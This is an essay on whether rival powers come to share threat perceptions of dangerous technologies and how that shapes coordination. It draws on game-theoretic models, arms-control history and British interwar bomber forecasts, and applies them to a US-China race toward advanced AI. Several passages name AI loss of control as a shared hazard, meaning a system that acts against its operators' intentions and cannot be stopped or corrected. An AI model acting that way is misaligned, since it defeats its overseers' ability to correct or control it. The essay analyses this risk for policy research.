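# Do great powers come to share a view of a dangerous new technology, and what happens to coordination when they do not?

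## What it means for rivals to agree about a threat

Rival great powers have more than once built the same dangerous technology at roughly the same time. They did so with bombers, hydrogen bombs and biological weapons in the twentieth century, and the United States and China are doing so now with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Does each side come to fear what it is building, and do both fear the same thing about it? Does it matter if one side comes to fear it years before the other? The answers affect coordination, which here means any arrangement between rivals to reduce a danger, from an emergency telephone line to a limit on development.

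Political scientists call the judgement that something is a threat "threat perception". Miguel (2013), in *Threat Perception in International Relations*, defines it as one international actor's perception that another actor, or something that actor does, threatens its security. This definition doesn't quite fit dangerous technologies, since a laboratory leak or a runaway computer program can do harm that no rival intended. A wider definition fits better, in which threat perception is a government's judgement of whether something could do it serious harm, how likely that harm is, and how soon it could come. Two governments' judgements of the same danger converge when they move towards each other, and diverge when the difference between them lasts or grows.

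Public events are a poor guide to whether rivals agree about a threat. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work, but the US government uses it more loosely, for advanced AI in general. The two texts therefore probably describe the same technology, but they don't show whether the two governments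 fear the same thing about it.

### Three things to fear

A government can fear a technology because of who might hold it or because of what it might do to everyone. Rival threat is the danger that the other power will gain a weapon or use it against you. Third-party threat is the danger that other states or groups will obtain the technology. Shared hazard is the danger that it will harm everyone, its owner included, through accident, escalation or loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI in nearly the same way, into rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. For AI, the shared hazard that gets the most attention is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

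In actual talks, governments discuss some of these kinds of threat and leave out others. Before the September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed uncontrolled AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The first is a shared hazard and the second is a third-party threat, so neither concerns what the two governments fear from each other.

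Two equally worried states can still be far from agreement. In an invented example, Arden and Brovia are both developing a new weapon. Each government asks its advisers how likely the weapon is to do the country serious harm within ten years, and by what route. For simplicity, we assume the routes are separate, so their probabilities can be added together.

| Source of harm | Arden's estimate | Brovia's estimate |
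|---|---|---|
| Rival threat | 15% | 4% |
| Shared hazard | 1% | 10% |
| Third-party threat | 4% | 6% |
| Total | 20% | 20% |

Both governments are equally alarmed. Brovia, which mostly fears an accident, proposes that both sides stop work. Arden's ministers think this would mean giving up their best protection against Brovia to avoid a danger they put at one in a hundred, and they start to wonder about Brovia's motives. The deal most likely to succeed would keep the weapon from other countries, though its spread is neither government's main fear.

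Matching estimates would not always help, either. If both governments put the rival threat at 15%, Arden would fear a Brovian weapon and Brovia an Ardenian one, and each would want the other to stop. That can lead to a bargain or to two crash programmes. Both sides fear the same event only in the case of the shared hazard. Third-party threats come close, unless the third party is an ally of one of them.

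A government can recognize a shared hazard and still act as if it did not, if it fears falling behind a rival more. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of when self-interest would lead states to pause, includes a case in which both states acknowledge that a race will probably end in ruin but race anyway, because each fears the other's head start more.

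### Content, timing and common knowledge

Two governments agree in content when they fear the same thing for broadly the same reasons. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of such agreement. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. It therefore used the everyday meaning, which covers both a thing that fails to run according to set rules or human wishes and people who lose the ability to steer it. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, uses the phrase for systems that operate outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A factory robot that ignores its program but that an engineer can still switch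 off would fit the first part of the Chinese definition but fall well short of the Report's. Two delegations could therefore sign a sentence about loss of control and mean different things by it.

Timing matters even when rivals end up believing the same thing. Suppose one government becomes convinced of a shared hazard ten years before its rival. Until the rival agrees, it has nobody to bargain with and may keep building the weapon. By the time the rival is convinced, factories, war plans and careers depend on it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the same worry about superintelligence, that the uncertainty may clear up only after relations have soured beyond repair or someone has built a system nobody can control. With AI, even a shorter delay may matter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months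 ahead of Chinese ones. A two-year lag in belief would be more than three times as long as that lead.

Earlier alarm is not always safer, because what governments fear matters as much as when they begin to fear it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. That complacency leads them to underrate the risk of losing control of it, but it may also make preventive war less likely, since a state would probably not attack a nuclear-armed rival over a project that looks harmless. A government might attack before trying diplomacy if it came to believe its rival was close to a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to let one state overcome all others, including their nuclear deterrents).

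A second-order belief is what one government thinks the other believes, and it can be wrong even when the two agree. A belief is common knowledge when both sides hold it, know that the other does, know that the other knows, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a picnic. Two diners have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on her face and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped it off. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other diner would have realized at once that she was the messy one and wiped her face. Since the other diner did not, each concludes that her own face must be messy too, and at the second ring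 both wipe. The cook told them nothing new about the sauce, but his announcement made it common knowledge that somebody was messy, and without it neither would have wiped her face.

Governments can get stuck in the same way. If two governments privately fear an accident and neither admits it, each may mistake the other's silence for confidence and plan accordingly. An open admission would change that, but a rival might read it as loss of nerve, a risk the diners did not face.

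Common knowledge does not guarantee cooperation. The Encyclopedia retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help, and both understand the situation perfectly. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once her neighbour's crop is in, so she gives none, and both lose part of their harvest. Cooperation also does not require an infinite series of "I know that you know". In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) points out that simple mathematical models predict that people will fail to coordinate in situations where coordinating would be rational, and he blames the models' common-knowledge assumptions. For two governments, a few reliable levels of this knowledge are probably enough.

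Even a few levels of belief about each other's beliefs can be unreliable. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, speaking at the White House, stressed keeping AI under human control. The two statements are compatible on a generous reading, but Xi's did not confirm Trump's claim about China's position.

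### Grades of coordination

The least demanding arrangement between rivals is an emergency channel, which either side can use to warn or question the other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the planned US–China channel for AI incidents would be another example.

Under rules of conduct, each side refrains from certain acts but keeps the technology. For example, several states have given assurances that they will not let AI make nuclear launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such an assurance, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launches.

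When governments agree to limit deployment, they restrict how many missiles they field and where, or which AI systems their companies may release, while research continues. Limits on development slow or stop work on the technology itself, as proposals for a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI would do.

Coordination higher on this scale requires greater sacrifices and, usually, more shared belief. A hotline requires almost no sacrifice and makes sense to any two governments that think an accident could be mistaken for an attack. Under a limit on development, a state gives up a weapon that might have won it a war. Its leaders are unlikely to agree unless they think the weapon endangers them more than its absence would, and that the rival's leaders have reached a similar view and will not secretly continue development. Because nobody can be sure of that, the more demanding agreements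 rely on verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is complying. A government must then fear the technology enough to let foreign inspectors near its secrets. AI makes verification harder. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is not easy to count. They add that better algorithms may eventually allow superintelligence to run on widely available hardware.

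Even a hotline requires some agreement about which incidents are dangerous enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

The highest grades are also only loosely linked to belief. A government may renounce a weapon because it is expensive or of little military use, or because a ban would hurt the rival more. It may also hold back without agreeing about anything, because a rival deters it by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a version for AI in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks dominance. The threatening state need not decide whether it fears the project's success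 or its failure, because a rival that controls a superintelligence and a rival that loses control of one are both dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that it is unclear whether cyberattacks could disable such a project.

### How anyone can tell what a government believes

Parts of one state's bureaucracy may perceive a threat differently, so a phrase like "Moscow feared" is a simplification. *The Decision-Making Process and Threat Perception* lists reasons for these differences, including education, institutional rivalries, and the quantity and quality of the information each part receives. Coordination depends on what the people who could approve or reject it believed, and they may not be the people who gave the speeches.

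Speeches are weak evidence of what leaders believe, because leaders use them to influence voters, allies and the rival. A government that wants its opponent to slow down has reason to talk about shared dangers whether or not it believes in them. Private records are better evidence because officials have less reason to perform when they write to colleagues, although an air force asking for money has reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength. Choices that would have been foolish unless the government believed in the danger, such as building shelters or cancelling a promising weapon, are better still.

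CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. These are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. A government can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, so some speeches count as costly signals. It can also sink money into testing facilities, or commit to later costs, such as continuing checks on the chips in its data centres. Or it can invest up front in something that may earn the money back, such as AI models whose workings people can interpret.

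Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 to test which signals observers find convincing. They applied statistical learning to more than 18,000 declassified documents to compare Soviet actions, public statements and private statements with the White House's running assessment of Soviet resolve. Material actions moved the assessment most. Private statements moved it more than public ones, which were noisier. These results are evidence of what swayed the White House, whose assessment could have been wrong. They also concern willingness to fight over Berlin, which is easier to demonstrate than fear of an accident. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives a reason to think words can still be informative. A threat can sour a whole relationship, so a state that makes one anyway reveals something, even if the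 threat takes no effort to make and nobody else hears it.

Conduct is also open to interpretation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This is the right kind of evidence, but it has more than one possible explanation. A government might sell chips because it sees no race, because the chip makers lobbied well, or because it hopes to keep its rival dependent. And a state that was racing and hid it well would look much like one that was not racing. Historians of the Cold War can check such guesses against opened archives, at least on the American side, but there are no such archives for AI yet.

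Two rivals may sign a treaty against a weapon for reasons other than a shared fear of it, such as cost, domestic politics or a common wish to keep third parties out. If the treaty itself counted as proof of shared fear, the claim that shared fear produces agreements could never fail, because every agreement would confirm it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* comes close to this when it assumes that states willing to negotiate limits would be likely to share the conviction that AI is dangerous. That is a sensible working assumption for someone drafting a treaty, but it would be circular as history. Evidence of what each side believed has to predate the agreement and come from somewhere other than its text, and it has to be weighed against the other explanations.

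Two governments can agree about the danger of a weapon and still fail to reach a deal. This can happen in a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. A failed negotiation therefore does not show that the two sides saw the danger differently.

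## Why states judge the same weapon differently, and when that blocks agreement

Two governments may disagree about a weapon because one knows something the other does not, or because they interpret the same facts differently. A negotiator needs to know which, because sharing evidence may persuade a government that lacked it but not one that started from different assumptions. Even when two governments agree about a weapon, the inspections that would settle their doubts about each other may expose military secrets.

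### What makes a government afraid

Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory (1987) holds that states fear a rival more when it is powerful, nearby, well armed for attack and apparently aggressive. Rivals' situations seldom match in all these respects, so their fears can differ permanently even if both have their facts right. An island, for example, has less to fear from a neighbour's tanks than a country with a long land border does. However, Walt was explaining fear of other states, and his factors do little to explain fear of a weapon that might destroy its owner. Distance and allies offer less protection from that kind of danger, which is some reason to expect fears of it to converge more easily than fears of a rival.

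In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) put more weight on how vulnerable leaders feel, which may not match how vulnerable they are. He separated how much a government will sacrifice for extra safety from how hostile it thinks the other side is. Between the world wars, France consistently saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did, while the British thought conciliation might turn Germany into a supporter of the existing order. In the first years after 1918, France was also willing to sacrifice more for security, so it kept a larger army and reacted faster to German assertiveness. Walt's theory would attribute much of this to France's border with Germany, and the two explanations are hard to separate here.

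The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Leaders who don't grasp this tend to assume the rival knows their weapons are for defence, so when the rival objects, they take the objection as proof of its bad intentions. Jervis quotes US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who assured the Senate in 1949 that the NATO treaty concerned only armed aggression, and that any nation calling itself the target should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. On that reasoning, no Soviet protest could be a sign of fear. Leaders can also make the opposite error. British leaders who blamed the First World War partly on needless hostility were slow to see that Hitler wanted more than to redress limited grievances.

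Jervis's 1976 book on misperception gave a psychological reason why such errors last. People fit new information to what they already believe, so those who distrust a rival see its concessions as tricks. If so, the two governments' views will converge slowly, and evidence that would persuade a neutral observer may not change either government's view.

*In the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2013 article by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, found strong support for her theory of "selective attention", which holds that leaders and intelligence agencies judge an adversary's intentions from different evidence. According to the theory, leaders rely on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their opponents, and on whatever fits the theories they brought into office. Intelligence agencies rely on the adversary's arsenal, because they have spent years counting it. The article found mixed support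 for two other explanations, that observers revise their views when the arsenal grows or shrinks, and that they watch for actions that require sacrifice, such as joining a binding treaty or pulling out of a foreign war. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, the Reagan administration's view of it at the end of the Cold War, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany.

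A summit could therefore change a president's mind without changing his intelligence service's estimate. But all three cases concern how Western democracies judged the intentions of dictatorships, since the records on the other side were too thin, and judging a technology's dangers is a different problem. Dinner with a rival leader may convince a president that the rival doesn't want war, but he can't learn from it whether a laboratory can contain a virus. He is unlikely to have equally vivid evidence of a shared hazard until something goes wrong.

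Governments sometimes change their minds. Jervis cites a survey from the 1970s in which 36% of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether Moscow wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. Writing in 1987 about what the superpowers had learned from living with nuclear weapons, Joseph Nye distinguished simple from complex learning. In simple learning, a government keeps its goals and finds better ways to pursue them, for instance by putting stronger locks on its warheads. In complex learning, it revises the goals themselves. Some American analysts had done this by the early 1960s, when they argued that both sides would be safer if Soviet missiles could survive an American attack. Two rivals can do a great deal of simple learning, and build much better weapons as a result, without coming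 closer to agreement.

In 1992, Emanuel Adler credited the spread of these ideas to a network of American scientists and strategists who worked out the case for nuclear arms control, won a hearing in Washington and persuaded Soviet counterparts, whose later change of mind about missile defence is the best-known example. On this account, rivals come to share a view when their experts talk to each other and their leaders listen to the experts. But leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations of an adversary in favour of what they learned face to face, according to Yarhi-Milo in a Princeton Alumni Weekly *Q&A*. Experts may also win a hearing years earlier in one country than in the other.

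In 2023, Nathan Sears examined why great powers so often fail to treat dangers to all of humanity as security matters, and he attributed much of this failure to their rivalry. Leaders who regard a rival power as the main danger describe a new technology as a matter of national security rather than as a risk to humanity as a whole. If Sears is right, shared hazards get the least attention when relations are worst, which is also when a race is most likely.

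### Missing facts and different starting points

Suppose government A thinks a race to build a new weapon has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and government B thinks the chance is 5%. They could have reached these figures in two different ways.

In one version, A has information that B lacks. Both governments began by putting the chance that a race would end in disaster at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A then ran a secret test that went badly, a result 4.75 times as likely if a race would end in disaster as if it would not. Multiplying the odds by 4.75 gives 1 to 4, or 20%. If A shows B the results, B can do the same calculation and should also arrive at 20%.

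In the other version, both governments have already seen the test. A's estimate started at 5% and B's at about 1.1%, perhaps because B's engineers have a good record with other dangerous machines. The same calculation raises A's estimate to 20% and B's to 5%. A has nothing left to disclose that could narrow the gap.

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same assumptions and reason correctly, and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if each person has seen evidence that the other has not. This is because each person's estimate is evidence for the other. If you think the chance of something is 5% and a sensible colleague says 20%, you should suspect that she knows something you don't. So if two governments go on disagreeing openly, they started from different assumptions, at least one is reasoning badly, or they don't believe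 each other's stated figures.

States have good reason to doubt a rival's warning about a dangerous weapon. James Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war began from the fact that fighting harms both sides, so there should usually be a bargain that both prefer to it. They can miss that bargain because each has private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or because one side cannot commit itself to keeping the terms. Fearon was writing about military strength and resolve, but the same motive to misrepresent gives state B reason to discount state A's warning about a hazard, even when it is honest. A needs to offer evidence B can check, such as test data or an experiment B can repeat in its own laboratory, and that could mean giving away part of the design.

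Rational governments can start from different assumptions. Yarhi-Milo notes that Bayesian models, in which people revise their estimates by the rules of probability, do not require everyone to begin with the same beliefs. Learning is biased when two observers with the same beliefs and the same uncertainty react differently to the same costly signal. Historians will struggle to tell different starting beliefs from biased learning, because either can make a government look unmoved by evidence. With enough shared evidence, people who follow the rules of probability usually move closer together, even if they started far apart. But evidence about an unprecedented disaster accumulates slowly, and the most persuasive evidence would come only if the disaster happened.

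### A race between a worried state and a confident one

Jervis explains the problem of trust with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag to a rabbit, so his main reason to leave is the fear that someone else will. States in a trust dilemma face the same problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

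Governments can overlook the cooperative option. Jervis quotes part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum describes what would follow if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it does not mention the possibility that neither would.

Two states can face different dilemmas at the same time because they hold different beliefs. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to race for the new weapon. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, their efforts cancel out and each also gets 0. But if either or both race, there is a probability *d* of disaster, in which case each state loses 100 instead.

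Racing alone is therefore worth 10(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, or 10 − 110*d*. This is more than 0, the value of joint restraint, when *d* is below 1/11, or about 9%. The table gives the average result each state expects, with A still putting *d* at 20% and B at 5%.

| Outcome for the state | If disaster were impossible | A's expectation (20%) | B's expectation (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | +10 | −12 | +4.5 |
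| Holds back alone | −10 | −28 | −14.5 |
| Both race | 0 | −20 | −5 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. It races whatever A does, because racing gives it +4.5 rather than 0 if A holds back, and −5 rather than −14.5 if A races. A is in a trust dilemma. It would hold back if B did, but it can see that B will not, so it races and gets −20 rather than −28. The less worried state therefore determines the outcome. The two states' average estimate is 12.5%, well above the threshold, so a single government that held the average view would have preferred joint restraint.

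Even so, B expects to lose 5 in the race that follows and would rather both sides held back. Both governments therefore still want a deal, although their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of four. The only effect of their disagreement is that B would break the deal if it could do so safely.

B could become trustworthy without accepting A's estimate of 20%. To get from 5% to the threshold, its odds must rise from 1:19 to 1:10. One more test result would do this if that result were almost twice as likely when a race would end in disaster as when it would not. A could spend years trying to persuade B that the risk is 20% when 10% would be enough.

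In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They assume that states are rational and well informed about what superintelligence could do, because otherwise they would have no reason to race for it. This is a fair reply to advocates of racing who make the same assumption, but it leaves out a rival like B, which understands what it could gain from superintelligence and thinks the danger is small.

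Suppose instead that both states put the chance of disaster at 20%, so each would hold back if the other did, but A is unsure whether B will. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth −28(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth −12*p* − 20(1 − *p*). Holding back is at least as good only if *p* is 40% or more. For any chance of disaster *d* above the threshold, *p* must be at least (1 − *d*)/(10*d*), so A needs less confidence in B when both states see a greater danger. A must be 90% sure of B if they put the chance of disaster at 10%, but only 10% sure if they put it at 50%.

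All of this assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which may be wrong if competition makes both sides careless. If A thought its own entry would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to more than 28%, it would do better to stay out and let B race alone.

If the beliefs are again 20% and 5%, but A can watch B's laboratories and join the race the moment B starts, B can no longer race alone. It has to choose between 0 and −5, so it holds back, although it still thinks A is exaggerating. Jervis describes a similar effect for states that can survive being cheated. They can wait to see what the other side does, so they need not race out of fear that it might.

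A doesn't need perfect surveillance to deter B from cheating. Suppose A catches B in time with probability *q*, and otherwise B races alone. Cheating is then worth 4.5(1 − *q*) − 5*q* to B, which is negative once *q* exceeds 9/19, or about 47%.

A could also pay B to hold back. A payment worth 4.5 makes restraint as attractive to B as racing alone, and it is much less than the 20 A expects to lose in an open race. The payment might be money, access to a market or a concession in another dispute, as long as both governments value it equally. A must still be able to check that B has complied, or B could take the payment and race anyway. At least with these numbers, verification or compensation can therefore substitute for shared belief.

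### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think most agreements fail over verification. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. Rivals could in principle negotiate the balance of power that arming would produce and save the cost of arming. They rarely do, partly because they fear secret cheating. A state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in, but inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

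In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. If the monitoring state relies on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than under punishment for cheating, λ is the chance that one period's effort produces the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the arming state risks by cheating. *S* is the total value the deal creates for the two sides compared with having no deal, all of which the monitoring state could use to reward compliance. A successful attempt always comes to light, and monitoring exposes an unsuccessful one with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the next period's payoffs.

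Inspections raise τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But real inspections reveal more than cheating, and beyond some level the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep its word. In the race between A and B, A needed about a 47% chance of catching B in time. If B could not safely allow inspections that gave A more than a 40% chance, that deal would fail too.

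Their clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that concealed the programmes and protected him personally. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, even though some analysts pointed to the regime's fear for its own security. The trade-off between showing that he had disarmed and protecting himself explains Saddam's obstruction, but the officials' conclusion also depended on a wrong second-order belief about how he saw the inspections.

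Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships in the Washington and London naval treaties but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so each navy could count the others' ships without inspections. The British Admiralty thought inspections of land and air forces would reveal how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

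In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union both worried about what inspectors would see under a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Washington proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. On Coe and Vaynman's account, the 1987 treaty became possible after negotiators designed narrower inspections, which included a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. A possible competing explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev changed Western opinions of Soviet intentions by taking what Yarhi-Milo calls extremely costly actions during the same years.

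Coe and Vaynman give differences of belief a minor role. They argue that even a government that wants nuclear superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so such beliefs alone should not prevent a deal. The race between A and B supports them up to a point, since good monitoring made a deal possible there without changing anyone's mind. But their model cannot show how much disagreement about a weapon matters, because both states know everything about the situation except whether the arming state is cheating. The model also covers only the threat from a rival and leaves out accidents with a state's own weapon, so no state in it can underrate that danger.

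### Weapons that look like ordinary technology

The technology partly determines how severe the trade-off is. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, sort weapons by how easily an observer can tell them from civilian equipment and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the underlying technology. A weapon that looks civilian needs closer inspection, and if the technology is widely used, inspectors are likely to see things unrelated to the weapon as well.

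| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian equipment | Long-range missiles from 1970: best prospects | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell from civilian equipment | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of sites | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites from 1970: "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, which gave 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time. Five episodes fell in the dead zone, and only one of those, biotechnology, produced an arms control agreement. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems. The finding rests on only five episodes, and Vaynman and Volpe did the classifying themselves. They also looked only at the effect of technology, holding other influences constant, so their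 results don't show that technology matters more than politics.

Their most useful case here is the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons, because both superpowers recognized that a race to build such weapons could increase the risk of war. They negotiated in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 without success. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but could not find a way to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information they disclosed could create an unacceptable risk. Bad relations do not fully explain the failure, since the first talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979.

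Those missiles had once been hard to limit as well. In 1964 a proposed freeze failed partly because Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe credit this separation with making limits possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Both probably contributed, since satellite photographs are more useful when analysts can tell military missiles from space rockets.

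Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. An inspector may be unable to distinguish military from civilian AI without access to its inner workings, and what the inspector learned there could expose many other systems. This forecast goes beyond their data, because they left out technologies that merely enable or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell from civilian AI and would have few ties to the rest of the economy, the conditions under which verification has worked before. Both forecasts could be right, because one concerns military AI in general and the other a single enormous project. But Katzke and Futerman's forecast depends on the project being separate from commercial AI. If the companies that sell AI to banks and hospitals are also the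 closest to superintelligence, inspectors would need to look inside commercial products.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules of conduct instead of limits on possession, because effects are easier to observe than capabilities. They acknowledge that a violation would be discovered only after the damage was done. Late discovery may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but rules of conduct are no use against a weapon that gives its first owner a decisive advantage or that nobody can switch off.

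### Deals without shared fears, and shared fears without deals

Rivals that fear different things can still sign the same treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three purposes that arms control might serve: disarmament, stability and advantage. Policymakers have often pursued more than one at once, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can also enable arms control, according to the book's page on New Books Network.

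A government may, however, want the weapon too much to give it up. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the details of enforcement matter. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It also complains that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If hostile states won't limit such capabilities, better information about a shared hazard will achieve little.

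To see how such a state would affect the remedies, suppose the gain from racing alone in the race between A and B rises from 10 to 100 and nothing else changes. A state would then prefer racing alone to joint restraint as long as it put the chance of disaster below 50%, so even A, which puts it at 20%, would no longer hold back out of fear. B would expect to gain 90 by racing alone. Buying B off would take a payment of 90, far more than the 20 that A expects to lose if both race. Deterring B would take about a 95% chance of catching it in time, up from 47%, and inspections that thorough are the ones B is most likely to refuse.

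## Bombers and the atomic bomb, 1932–1949

Governments tried to ban bombing from the air in 1932–34 and to put atomic energy under international control in 1946, and failed both times. Historians have to work out what each side feared from speeches, forecasts and cables, whereas States A and B knew exactly what they thought the risk was. The records are still good enough to ask whether differences of belief caused these failures.

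### What the British expected from bombers

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and then Lord President of the Council, warned the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing. "The bomber will always get through," he said (reprinted in CSIS's *A Fear for the Future*, 2020). He thought an enemy could bomb any town within reach of an aerodrome in the first five minutes of a war, and that the question was whose morale would break first. Air power enthusiasts later quoted him to promote the bomber, but he was speaking in a debate on disarmament, as the commentary on Baldwin (1932), *The Air Threat*, points out.

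Baldwin's opponents accepted his claim. According to Airminded's *It's that quote again* (2019), Baldwin argued in a later debate that it proved Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while the Labour opposition argued that it proved air forces were futile. Even within one parliament, people who agreed about the danger disagreed about whether to arm or disarm.

In 1924 the British Air Staff assumed that each ton of bombs would kill or injure fifty people, a figure it took from German raids in 1917–18. In the 1930s officials multiplied each new estimate of enemy bomb tonnage by fifty, according to *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the British official history of the war. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed sixty days of attack, with as many as 600,000 people killed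 and 1.2 million injured. At fifty casualties per ton, this implies 600 tons of bombs a day. When reports from Barcelona in March 1938 suggested about seventy-two casualties per ton, the air raid planners adopted the higher figure. A committee of eminent psychiatrists thought mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

Enemy action killed 60,595 civilians in the United Kingdom during the whole war, according to *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, an appendix to the same history. That is about a tenth of the deaths the committee had assumed for two months, and it includes victims of shellfire, flying bombs and rockets. There were also roughly 237,000 recorded injuries. Deaths and injuries together came to about four casualties for each of the roughly 71,000 tons that fell on the country. Some injured people never reached a hospital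 or first-aid post, but they are unlikely to explain the twelvefold gap between this ratio and the committee's.

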